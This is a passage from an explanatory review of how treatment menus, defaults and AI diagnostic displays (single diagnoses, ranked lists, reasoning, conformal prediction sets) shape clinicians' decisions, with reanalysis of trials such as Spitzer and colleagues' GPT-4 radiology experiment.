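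| NSAIDs on offer | Physicians who chose one | If everyone picked at random | Under Luce's axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30.5% | 50% | 30.5% |
| Two | 55.2% | 67% | 47% |
| Three | 58.8% | 75% | 57% |
| Four | 55.2% | 80% | 64% |

In every row, physicians chose an NSAID less often than they would have by picking at random, so the current plan kept some advantage however long the menu was. The shortfall was about 20 percentage points with one NSAID, 12 with two, 16 with three and 25 with four. By this measure, adding a second NSAID reduced the current plan's advantage, but with four NSAIDs the advantage was at least as large as it had been with one.

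Random picking doesn't explain the jump in NSAID choices when physicians were offered two NSAIDs instead of one either. Suppose some physicians picked at random and the rest had already made up their minds. In the control group, half of the random pickers would have chosen the NSAID, and only 30.5% of the whole group chose it, so at most 61% can have been picking at random. A second NSAID raises a random picker's chance of choosing an NSAID from 50% to 67%, which could have added at most 10 points to the total, but the actual rise was 25 points. Altinger and colleagues argue more simply that random picking should have kept raising the total beyond two alternatives, and it did not.

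Luce's axiom fits the results better, predicting an average of about 56% across the three longer menus, compared with the observed 56.4%. The observed figures vary less across those menus than the predicted ones, but each comes from fewer than 70 physicians and has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the trial was too small to show whether the percentage levels off or keeps changing gradually as menus get longer.

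A rise can fit the axiom without being sensible. The researchers picked the NSAIDs to be interchangeable, so a physician who prefers oxycodone to one of them has little reason to change her mind when she sees another. Some physicians may have distrusted one particular NSAID and welcomed a substitute, but it's hard to believe that a quarter of the group did. Altinger and colleagues more plausibly suggest that physicians sort the menu into NSAIDs and everything else, and take the larger number of NSAIDs as an implicit recommendation.

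If that account is right, the researchers go too far in concluding that their findings challenge the idea that physicians show cognitive bias when they have several alternatives. The trial is good evidence against one such bias, the retreat to the status quo that Redelmeier and Shafir described. But if physicians treat the length of a menu as evidence about which treatment is better, that is also a bias, and in this trial it happened to favour the treatment the researchers preferred.

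### The current plan as the anchor

In these experiments the anchor was the treatment already under way, whereas the worry about AI is that physicians will anchor on its suggestion. This difference changes what the 2025 result implies for AI. The control group in the opioid case saw something close to a single-answer display, and about 70% of them rejected the suggested drug. When the alert named several drugs, more physicians followed its suggestions.

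Offering several alternatives may help if physicians tend to keep to an old plan, but if they tend to follow the AI, a list of variations on its top suggestion could make things worse. Gemma Altinger told The Medical Republic, in *‘Nudge’ tactics not always useful*, that NSAIDs might be contraindicated in people over 65, for whom an opioid may be the better choice. If an AI system overlooked the age of an older patient with back pain and listed three NSAIDs in identical type, it would give the three drugs equal weight but still steer the physician towards the wrong class.

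A menu that changes which treatments clinicians choose is steering them, even if it presents every option in the same way. Jeffrey Linder, one of the 2025 trial's authors, acknowledged this aim when he told Medical Economics (2025), "We're trying to make it easier for physicians to do the right thing". That is a reasonable goal when the problem is too many opioid prescriptions and the people who write the menu know which treatment is better. An equal-weight display, by contrast, is meant to leave the decision to the clinician when the AI may be wrong.

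The trial also can't show that physicians decided better with more alternatives. The researchers designed both cases so that staying with the plan and leaving it were each reasonable, and they told the physicians so. Treating more NSAID choices as "higher-quality care" requires a separate judgment that doctors prescribe too many opioids. A diagnosis, by contrast, usually has a right answer, so an experimenter can count how many physicians reach it.

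### Grouping and inferior options

If physicians respond to the number of menu lines on each side of a choice, a designer should be able to change their decisions without adding or removing a drug. Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set* with 84 primary care clinicians in the Chicago area, about half of those they approached. Each clinician read seven cases of acute respiratory infection and chose a treatment for each case from a menu.

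In cases where antibiotics were inappropriate, one version of the menu listed over-the-counter medicines individually and grouped the prescription drugs, and the other version did the reverse. In the remaining cases, where an antibiotic was appropriate, one version grouped the broad-spectrum drugs, which kill many kinds of bacteria, and the other grouped the narrow-spectrum ones. Clinicians could order the same treatments from either version. They were 11.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more aggressive treatment when the menu grouped the aggressive options than when it listed them individually (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 20.1).

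This is partition dependence in a medical menu, and Altinger and colleagues cite the study because it supports their explanation of their own result. It also separates the number of drugs from the number of lines on the menu, which their trial could not do. Adding NSAIDs to an alert increases both, but the Chicago menus changed only the lines. The interval is wide, though, and the cases covered only one kind of illness.

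Adding an option can also change how people choose among the existing ones. Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, asked 40 internal medicine residents to choose drugs for patients with depression, sinusitis and vaginitis. Some versions offered two drugs, while others added a third that was worse in every way than one of the original two but not the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug A works for 70% of patients and makes 20% nauseous, while drug B works for 60% and makes 10% nauseous. A third drug that works for 65% and makes 25% nauseous works more often than B, but it is worse than A on both counts, so there is no reason to choose it. Yet adding such a drug made residents more likely to choose the one it resembled, which in this example is A. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and the inferior option a decoy.

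A decoy seems to have the opposite effect from the second drug in the hip case, since the decoy draws choices toward a similar option and the second drug drives them away. This is probably because the decoy is easier to compare. A physician who sees that A beats the decoy on every measure has a reason to pick A, even though that reason has nothing to do with B. If two drugs are equally good, she has no such reason and, on Redelmeier and Shafir's account, may avoid both.

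Later work narrows the conditions under which decoys matter. *The Limits of Attraction* reports 19 experiments in which people learned about at least one feature of the options by seeing it, experiencing it, or some other non-numerical means. Attraction effects appeared when numbers described the options but not otherwise. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) cites this among several recent reasons to doubt how widely the effect applies. Most of this research is about consumer choices, and Schwartz and Chapman's experiment had only 40 participants. Still, a table of response rates and side-effect rates describes treatments with numbers, and an AI system could easily produce one that includes a decoy. A list of drug names alone is probably less likely to cause an attraction effect.

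### Defaults and position in hospital software

The most forceful way to favour an option is to make it the default, so that it takes effect unless the clinician changes it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review of hospital studies, describes a hospital that wanted more platelet counts after transfusions. Clinicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before the hospital made it the default, 59.4% while it was the default, and 7.5% after the hospital switched the default off. The hospital did not randomise anyone, but the rate rose and fell with the setting, which makes the change hard to attribute to anything else.

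All nine default changes in that review led to improvements, although several of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Other reviews also report mostly positive results. In *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings*, 84% of 43 nudges (changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open) had statistically positive results. Last and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of nudges for clinicians in *BMJ Open* in 2021. According to a summary by the Leonard Davis Institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they found that the most effective nudges tended to be the most assertive. These often changed a default or limited the decision to a few choices.

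*Effectiveness of clinician-directed default nudges* (2025), by Altinger and other colleagues, reports less encouraging results. It includes only randomised trials, of which there were six, each with between 767 and 21,331 participants or encounters. Reducing how often imaging took place by default probably led to large cuts in unnecessary scans for people receiving palliative radiotherapy. Lower default quantities of opioids may have reduced overuse, but in one instance they increased it. The effects were unclear for antibiotics in sepsis and risky drugs in older patients.

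The reviewers could pool results for only one kind of default, a preset of ten opioid tablets. Across three trials with 18,186 encounters, the pooled estimate was a 14.3-percentage-point reduction in large prescriptions, with a confidence interval from a 51.4-point reduction to a 22.9-point increase. The size and even the direction of the effect are therefore highly uncertain.

The reviews disagree partly because they include different studies. Only 36% of the studies in Last and colleagues' review were randomised, and a hospital that changes a setting and sees no difference may never publish the result. Clinicians also have more reason to override some defaults than others. A doctor may be content to leave an imaging schedule unchanged, but she has a reason to change the number of tablets if a patient is in severe pain.

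Being listed first in a drop-down menu gives a drug a milder advantage, because it is the quickest to find but the physician still has to select it. None of the menu experiments described here changed only the order of the drugs, so they don't show how much being first affects the choice. The platelet-count figures don't isolate that effect either, because a default saves the clinician both the search and the decision.

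An equal-weight display has no preselected option, which removes the strongest of these influences from the list itself. The decision still has a default, because a patient who is already taking a drug will keep taking it if the physician ignores the screen. This gives the current plan an advantage over every alternative on the list, even when all the options are formatted alike.

### Suggested alternatives in working clinics

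*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested a list of alternative treatments on real prescriptions. The trial included 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Massachusetts and southern California, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription*. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three interventions. The one closest to an AI display was a pop-up window that suggested other treatments when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that did not call for one. Another required clinicians to write a note justifying the antibiotic, and the third compared their prescribing with that of their peers.

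The note and the peer comparison reduced inappropriate prescribing significantly, but the suggested alternatives did not. Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) points out that only the two successful interventions had a social component. A clinician can close a pop-up list of alternatives without anyone knowing, but it is harder to ignore a colleague who may read her note, or a message that she prescribes more antibiotics than her peers.

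Inappropriate prescribing fell by similar amounts with all three interventions. Balbi reports in *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* that the rate fell over 18 months from 22% to 6% with suggested alternatives, 23% to 5% with written justification and 20% to 4% with peer comparison. Most of that fall was not caused by the interventions. The two successful ones beat the control condition by only 5.2 and 7.0 percentage points, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, so the rate must also have dropped by roughly 11 points in the control practices. The control clinicians had also received education about antibiotics, had volunteered for a trial and knew that researchers were watching.

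Subtracting 11 points from the 16-point fall with suggested alternatives leaves about 5, nearly as much as the smaller of the two significant effects. This rough arithmetic ignores the trial's statistical adjustments, but it suggests that "no significant effect" here means the researchers could not rule out zero, not that the list did nothing.

Clinicians may also fail to notice a list. Altinger's team tried an alert in practice that appeared when clinicians ordered opioids for back pain. The Medical Republic reports that fewer than half the clinicians who received it could recall seeing it, even though the team had muted repeat alerts to avoid tiring them. The software could not recognise patients with fractures or other reasons for different treatment, so the alert also appeared when its advice did not fit, and a few irrelevant alerts give clinicians good reason to stop reading them.

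### Why vignettes and clinics disagree

The list of alternatives had a large effect in the 2025 vignettes and a small, uncertain one in the antibiotic trial. The results differ partly because Altinger and colleagues compared several suggestions with one, while Meeker and colleagues compared a pop-up of suggestions with no pop-up. A clinic that found its alert did little would still not know whether an alert with fewer or more suggestions would have worked better.

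Attention probably accounts for much of the rest. In a vignette experiment, the menu is on the page and the physician has to answer before she can continue. If the 25-point effect of a second NSAID were real but fewer than half of clinicians noticed the alert, the average effect across all clinicians would be at most about 12 points. Vignettes also leave out the patient asking for oxycodone, the other patients waiting and the consequences of being wrong. Physicians' reported choices may therefore differ from their actual ones for reasons unrelated to the menu.

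Vignettes are still the better way to find out which feature of a display matters, because researchers can change one line of a menu and keep everything else the same. If Tannenbaum and colleagues had rearranged the menus for seven cases in each of 47 practices, they could not have known that the patients were the same. But small changes in a written case can reverse the result, as the three versions of the hip patient show. A trial in clinics can show whether prescriptions change and whether the change lasts, but its interventions usually combine several features, such as an interruption, a list and the message that the first choice was wrong.

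Altinger and colleagues call for trials in clinical settings of alerts that offer two or more alternatives. The most useful trial would randomise clinicians to receive alerts with either one suggestion or several, and record whether each clinician opened the alert. It would also need to include cases in which the suggestions were wrong for the patient. Otherwise, if longer lists made physicians follow the software more often, that would always look like an improvement.

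## Clinicians given one AI diagnosis or several

Unlike most of the treatment menus, an AI system's list of diagnoses can leave out the right answer. The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is the most direct comparison of one AI diagnosis with several, because it also included a group that worked without AI.

### One diagnosis, five diagnoses or a chain of reasoning

In late 2025, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists had to type their diagnoses, so the form gave them no answers to choose from.

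The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into four groups, one of which had no AI. The other three saw output from a February 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, including its mistakes. One saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five diagnoses in descending order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third saw one diagnosis and the step-by-step reasoning that led to it.

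One patient was a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. GPT-4 received the same case for each output, and only the instructions about format changed. The step-by-step output gave metastatic melanoma of the eye as the diagnosis. The single-diagnosis output gave metastatic cancer and added that it might have started as a melanoma in the eye. The list of five diagnoses ran from metastatic carcinoma, labelled "Best Fit", to sarcoidosis, labelled "Least Likely", and did not include melanoma.

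| What radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy of the AI output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 | 80% |

The list did 2.5 points worse than the single diagnosis, but chance could easily produce a gap that small between groups of 30 and 24 people. The step-by-step reasoning outperformed the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3), a gap less likely to be due to chance. The reasoning display, the most successful format in this experiment, also named only one diagnosis but gave a longer explanation.

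The length of the AI output alone doesn't explain the result. The output averaged about 63 words for the single diagnosis, 189 for the reasoning and 209 for the list, so the radiologists who did best and those who gained least from AI had similar amounts to read. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the length of the output, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the list group scored 4.8 points below the group without AI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.1 points below). This figure deserves less weight than the unadjusted one because the list format itself adds reading time, and adjusting for that time removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

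The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format based on its staff's ratings would probably have missed the difference in accuracy.

### Where the list helped and where it hurt

The accuracy of the AI output varied between formats, as the melanoma case shows, so the groups differed in more than the display. Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this in two ways, one of which was a statistical model that accounted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In that model, the odds of a correct answer with reasoning were about 2.8 times as high as with the list and about 1.7 times as high as with the single diagnosis.

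The other analysis compared the groups only on cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with one diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning, so reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list.

This second comparison covers only eight cases. The 24 radiologists without AI scored 77.60%, which works out as 149 right answers out of 192, or eight answers each, and the other three percentages also fit eight cases. The AI was almost certainly right in all of them, because the 30 radiologists with the list made only 10 mistakes in 240 answers, and they would probably have made more if the AI had misled them in any case. The comparison therefore suggests that showing five diagnoses does no harm when the AI is right, but it can't show how radiologists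 react when the AI is wrong.

The effect on the other 12 cases follows from the overall averages, because the eight cases make up 40% of the total:

effect on the other 12 = (overall effect − 0.4 × effect on the eight) / 0.6

For the list, this is (2.5 − 0.4 × 18.2) / 0.6, or about −8 points.

| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | One diagnosis | Five ranked diagnoses | One diagnosis with reasoning |
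|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cases | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Eight cases where the AI was right in every format | +12.0 | +18.2 | +16.4 |
| Other 12 cases | +0.3 | −8.0 | +9.4 |

By this calculation, the list was the best display for the eight cases and the worst for the other 12. The AI's accuracy on those 12 does not explain the difference between the list and the reasoning format, because the list included the right diagnosis in eight of them and the reasoning format also named it in eight. The single-diagnosis format was right in seven.

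If the list did no harm in the eight of those 12 cases where it included the right diagnosis, it must have lowered accuracy by about 24 points on average in the other four. This resembles the earlier example of small gains in most cases and large losses in a few. However, this estimate has no margin of error. The margin for the overall effect, across 20 cases, is already 6.5 points either way, and it must be larger for 12 cases, so the 8-point loss could be due to chance.

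Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped because radiologists could check each step against their own knowledge. They suggest that the list hindered radiologists by narrowing the diagnoses they considered, as a fault tree can narrow the causes people consider for a breakdown. In their discussion, they describe the list as lacking explicit reasoning for each option, but in their methods they report that each diagnosis came with a short justification. The list in the melanoma case gave at least a sentence for every entry. The study therefore compared brief reasoning about five diagnoses with much more detailed reasoning about one.

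A fairer comparison would give each of the five diagnoses as much reasoning as the single one received. That would take about 940 words per patient, which few radiologists would read. Two diagnoses with full reasoning would take under 400 words.

### How often radiologists followed wrong advice

When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, 63% to 80% of answers in the experiment's list group matched it, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was accurate. The figure was 25% to 31% in the single-diagnosis group and 30% with reasoning. When the AI was right, 75% to 88% of answers matched its diagnosis with the list, 81% to 90% with one diagnosis and 91% to 94% with reasoning.

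Radiologists who saw five diagnoses were more than twice as likely to accept a wrong one as those who saw a single diagnosis, and somewhat less likely to accept a right one. This result counts against lists, but it rests on very few cases. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in five of the 20 cases in the single-diagnosis format and in four in the format with reasoning, and the errors were not all for the same patients. Radiologists will accept a wrong diagnosis more often if it looks plausible on the scan, whatever the format.

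It is also unclear which cases counted as wrong for the list. Spitzer and colleagues state that they measured adherence to the list's first diagnosis, which was right in 13 cases, while the list as a whole included the right answer in 16. Each of the 30 radiologists answered every case, so each percentage should correspond to a whole number of answers. The two figures for right advice, 87.7% and 75.0%, fit ten cases and six cases (263 of 300 answers and 135 of 180), but 13 cases cannot be divided to produce both percentages. The same check gives the expected 15 and 16 cases for the other two formats. The "wrong" cases for the list were therefore probably the four in which all five diagnoses were wrong.

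If so, the adherence figures may also count a match with any of the five diagnoses. A radiologist who made her own mistake would then have had five chances to match the AI, compared with one in the other groups, so adherence would look higher in the list group even if she had ignored the list. Spitzer and colleagues report that counting all five diagnoses gives consistent results, but that doesn't establish which matches the published figures count.

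If the radiologists mostly picked the first of the five wrong diagnoses, its position and "Best Fit" label may have drawn them to it, and an equal-weight display might help by removing both. If they spread their answers across the five, the list itself anchored them, and an equal-weight display of the same diagnoses would have the same problem.

Adherence also includes mistakes that radiologists would have made without help, since a scan that misleads GPT-4 may well mislead a person in the same way. The researchers have published their data, so someone could use the control group to subtract those mistakes for each diagnosis on each list.

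Even a large anchoring effect would not mean that the radiologists relied on the AI too much overall. Spitzer and colleagues note that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Those who saw the single diagnosis or the reasoning would have scored higher on average if they had always copied the AI's diagnosis. The comparison is less simple for the list, because the model scored 80% if a correct diagnosis anywhere among the five counted, whereas radiologists had to choose one. They would have scored 65% by always choosing the top entry.

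### Electrocardiograms read with one label or a set

*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reported results more favourable to showing several options. In the study, 62 cardiologists read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The study used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which people stand in for some or all of the system that participants believe they are using. For each recording, one group received a single label as advice and the other received a set of possible labels.

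Cardiologists who received sets were more accurate than those who received single labels, particularly on complex recordings (Cohen's d = 0.53) and if they had less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that about 70% of the cardiologists with sets did better than the average cardiologist with single labels, and a d of 0.67 means that about 75% did.

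Both estimates are rough. If each group had 31 people and the first figure compares their average scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 1.04, so the benefit could be negligible or very large. The figure for less experienced cardiologists is even less certain because it comes from only part of the sample. *Research and Innovation in Healthcare* (Carreiro, 2024), a presentation that appears to describe the same study before publication, makes the more cautious claim that sets "tend to outperform" single values.

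Showing a set of diagnoses can improve accuracy without reducing anchoring. Suppose a single label is right for 75% of recordings and a set of three includes the right label for 95% (these numbers are invented). For a fifth of the recordings, only cardiologists shown the set would see the right label. They should do better even if both groups are equally inclined to accept what they see. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, researchers can also control how often the set contains the right label, so the gain may partly reflect their choices.

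This is still a benefit that a hospital might reasonably want. To find out whether the set also makes cardiologists less likely to follow bad advice, researchers would need to look at recordings for which neither display included the right label. In the radiology experiment, the harm from the list seems to have come from cases where it lacked the right diagnosis.

The two tasks also differ in their range of possible diagnoses, which may matter. An ECG system chooses from a fixed group of labels, so a cardiologist may still think of a label missing from the set, as the students in the firefighter experiment thought of the third possibility. A radiologist looking at a mass on a scan has a much longer and less definite list of possibilities, more like the causes of a car that won't start.

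Written explanations raised accuracy further in the ECG study (d = 0.62). Carreiro reports that human experts wrote these explanations and that they helped only in the more complex cases. Reasoning also helped in the radiology experiment, but an expert's explanation is likely to be more reliable than one from an AI model that has just made a mistake. When Jabbour and colleagues added image-based explanations to deliberately biased predictions, clinicians did not become significantly better at resisting those predictions.

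### Earlier displays of several diagnoses

Researchers had tried other ways of showing several possibilities before large language models could write a differential diagnosis. Dermatology suited this because image classifiers already calculate a score for each type of lesion. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, records the output each study used. Muñoz-López and colleagues used the top three diagnoses for patients in Chile. In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues used several displays: a probability for each type of lesion, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and images of similar lesions.

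These displays can make the same calculation look very different. Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a 60% chance of being a harmless mole, a 30% chance of being a melanoma and a 10% chance of being another kind of benign growth. A screen with all three probabilities shows a mole as the most likely diagnosis. A screen with only the probability of malignancy shows 30%, which most dermatologists would consider alarming. Neither is misleading, but the first prompts the reader to name the lesion and the second to decide whether to remove it.

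Instead of weighting several diagnoses equally, which hides how likely each one is, an AI could also show the probability of each. A high probability beside the first diagnosis could still anchor a physician.

Similar images seem to steer clinicians less than one AI diagnosis or several, because they name no preferred diagnosis. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* reports a test in which nine participants classified skin lesions with and without six similar images chosen by an algorithm. The images raised their accuracy from 62.2% to 84.9%. The diagnosis shared by most of the six images was right 89% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better on average by always choosing it, although the two who had been most accurate without help did better than the majority diagnosis.

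Images of the same size and prominence can still favour one diagnosis. If five of the six show melanomas, a reader can see which diagnosis the algorithm supports. Physicians who were offered several anti-inflammatory drugs beside one opioid may have interpreted their options in the same way. To make the display neutral, a designer would have to show equal numbers of images for each diagnosis, but the reader would then lose the information that made the majority right 89% of the time.

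*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a more recent AI model, PanDerm, also improved clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin cancer, by 11% on close-up images taken with a dermatoscope. It improved the differential diagnoses of healthcare providers who were not dermatologists by 16.5%, across 128 skin conditions. Both figures measure the overall benefit of the AI's help, without isolating how much of it depended on seeing several diagnoses.

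McDuff and colleagues studied physicians who saw differential diagnoses written by a large language model. According to Spitzer and colleagues, these physicians sometimes did worse than the model alone. Physicians who accepted everything the model suggested would have done exactly as well as the model, so those who did worse must have rejected or overlooked some of its right answers. This is a different problem from automation bias, which Spitzer and colleagues describe just before they mention this result.

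Both problems can occur in the same group. The radiologists with five diagnoses failed to follow right advice between 12% and 25% of the time, and they often accepted wrong advice. An equal-weight display might lead clinicians to accept wrong advice less often but also to miss right advice more often.

### Whether a list makes clinicians agree

If several clinicians see the same AI output, their diagnoses may become more alike. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) measured this with AMIE, a medical AI system that Google built on its Gemini models. Five ophthalmologists wrote 100 cases, each leading to one main diagnosis. Nine other clinicians worked through them, with a resident, a subspecialty fellow and a consultant assigned to each case. Each clinician first wrote down their three most likely diagnoses and a plan, then read AMIE's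 response and could revise their answers.

AMIE gave a confidence level for each diagnosis, listed the arguments for and against it, and identified the most likely one. It also recommended tests and treatment. This was very different from presenting several diagnoses with equal weight.

| | First diagnosis right before seeing AMIE's response | First diagnosis right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
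| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |
| All nine | 83.7% | 87.3% |

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 83.0% of cases. If the ophthalmologists had always adopted it, their accuracy would have fallen slightly, so they must have been selective about when to follow it. The residents' figure also shows that at least one of them gave up a correct first diagnosis. With only three people at each grade, the differences between grades may be due more to those individuals than to experience.

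The three ophthalmologists assigned to a case agreed on the first diagnosis in 66% of cases before they saw the AI's response and in 77% afterwards. Agreement across their first two diagnoses rose from 76% to 86%, and across all three diagnoses from 81% to 91%.

Agreement can rise because people correct their mistakes or because they adopt the same new one. The ophthalmologists gave 300 answers in total, and the number with the right diagnosis in first place rose from 251 to 262. If each of those 11 extra right answers came from the only person who had disagreed with two correct colleagues, they would account for the whole 11-case increase in agreement. That would be an unlikely coincidence, so some of the new agreement may have been on wrong diagnoses. A table of what each trio agreed on before and after would settle the question.

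The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from the AI. No group reconsidered its answers without seeing AMIE's response, and some people notice a mistake when they look at a case again. The ophthalmologists revised their differential diagnosis in 32.3% of cases (about 97), for a net gain of 11 correct first diagnoses. Many of the revisions must have changed something else, such as the order of the second and third diagnoses. Several of the researchers work for Google, which is another reason to want a replication.

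The image-retrieval study reports that agreement between participants also improved, with Cohen's kappa rising from 0.35 to 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each participant classified a different set of images, so the increase can't show that two people became more likely to give the same lesion the same diagnosis. It is better evidence that participants agreed more with the correct labels. Their accuracy scores did move closer together, with the standard deviation falling from 12.7 to 7.1 points.

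When clinicians converge on the same diagnosis, second opinions catch fewer mistakes. Suppose two ophthalmologists are each wrong in 16% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong in only 2.6% of cases. If both instead adopt the first diagnosis from the same AI system, and it is wrong in 17% of cases, both will be wrong in 17%, and the second opinion will catch none of those mistakes. Real clinicians fall between these extremes, because they tend to find the same cases hard but few of them copy every AI suggestion.

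A ranked list gives every clinician the same diagnosis to start from. An equal-weight display might preserve more disagreement, especially if the software shuffled the order for each clinician and not just for each patient, so that two colleagues looking at the same case saw different diagnoses first. The second clinician would then be less likely to repeat the error when the diagnosis the AI would have ranked first was wrong, but the two could also end up disagreeing in the more common cases where it was right.

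### What first place is worth

The radiology and ophthalmology studies both report where on the list the right diagnosis appeared, so they show how much information an equal-weight display would hide.

| Position of the right diagnosis | GPT-4, 20 radiology cases | AMIE, 100 eye cases |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 83% |
| Second | 15% | 8% |
| Third | 0% | 1% |
| Fourth or fifth | 0% | Not reported |
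| Not among those counted | 20% | 8% |

Spitzer and colleagues point out that GPT-4 does not calculate explicit probabilities when it ranks diagnoses. The ranking was still informative, because GPT-4's first diagnosis was right more than four times as often as its second. For AMIE, the ratio was about ten to one. If these ratios held in general, a physician would need findings of her own that favoured the second diagnosis by more than about four to one to justify choosing it over GPT-4's first, and by about ten to one with AMIE.

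The correct diagnosis was never third, fourth or fifth on GPT-4's list, so showing two diagnoses would have covered as many patients as showing five, with far fewer wrong ones for a radiologist to consider. Giving equal weight to two diagnoses would also probably sacrifice less accuracy than giving equal weight to five, since a physician who picked at random would be right 40% of the time with two and 16% with five. Twenty cases are too few to set a general limit, however, and a third or fourth diagnosis could still be worth showing if it was dangerous and treatable.

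The first diagnosis on a ranked list has an advantage both because physicians read it first and because they believe the AI ranked it as the most likely. Neither Spitzer and colleagues nor Sevgi and colleagues shuffled the order or compared a ranked list with an unranked one, so their results can't separate the effect of position from the effect of trust in the ranking. Experiments with lay participants have tested unranked sets, but their results may not apply to physicians, who have medical knowledge of their own.

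A vignette experiment could separate the effect of a diagnosis's position from the effect of trust in the AI's ranking. Every physician would see the same diagnoses in a separately shuffled order. Half would read that the order had no meaning, and the other half that it ran from most to least likely, which the researchers would correct afterwards. If physicians in both halves chose a diagnosis more often when it was listed first, position alone would be enough to influence them. Any additional increase in the second half would come from trust in the ranking. A third group, shown the AI's real ranking, would show how much that information improves accuracy.

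Such an experiment would need many more cases of wrong advice than researchers have used so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of physicians who choose a particular wrong diagnosis, each group would have to give about 350 answers to cases in which the AI was wrong. Each would need more in practice, because answers from the same physician tend to be similar. In the radiology experiment, the single-diagnosis group gave 120 such answers and the reasoning group 92.

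## Unranked prediction sets tested on lay participants

A designer who shows several diagnoses has to decide how many to show. The radiology experiment always showed five, although the right one was never lower than second on the list. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that chooses the number case by case, so a physician might see one diagnosis for one patient and four for the next. The resulting prediction sets contain the right label at a rate the designer picks in advance. In 2024, two research teams published tests of such sets on members of the public, who labelled photographs and short texts.

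### How conformal prediction chooses the options

The method needs a model that gives a probability to every label on a fixed list, and a batch of cases with known answers that the model did not train on. The common version has three steps, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

1. Score each held-out case by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. If the model gave the right diagnosis 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model was far from the right answer.
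2. Sort the scores and pick a threshold. With *n* held-out cases and a tolerated error rate α, it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 10% error rate, it is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability for every label, and show each label whose result is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.88. The set then includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.12. In the following example, the model assigns probabilities to five diagnoses for each of two patients with drooping eyelids (all the numbers are invented).

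| Diagnosis | Easy case: probability | In the set? | Hard case: probability | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myasthenia gravis | 0.91 | Yes | 0.28 | Yes |
| Lambert–Eaton syndrome | 0.05 | No | 0.17 | Yes |
| ALS | 0.02 | No | 0.34 | Yes |
| Botulism | 0.01 | No | 0.13 | Yes |
| Stroke | 0.01 | No | 0.08 | No |

The 90% comes from ranking the 99 held-out patients and the new patient by the score of their true diagnosis, from lowest to highest. If shuffling the 100 patients would make no difference, the new patient is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. At 90 of those ranks, her score is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes her diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor, although the sets must then be longer to reach 90%.

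This simple score can produce an empty set when the model is least certain. If a model spread its probability evenly over ten diagnoses, each would get 0.10 and none would reach the 0.12 threshold. Both 2024 trials used a more elaborate score called RAPS, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label downwards and penalises long sets.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose nine in ten patients have common diseases and their sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, while the sets for patients with rare diseases contain it 45% of the time. The average is still 90%, but a physician who reads "90%" beside the set for a patient with a rare disease would think it twice as likely to contain the right diagnosis as it is.

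People who know the method make this mistake too. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that call the sets "personalized". *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that when a set at the 95% level contains two diseases, the patient has one or the other with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading.

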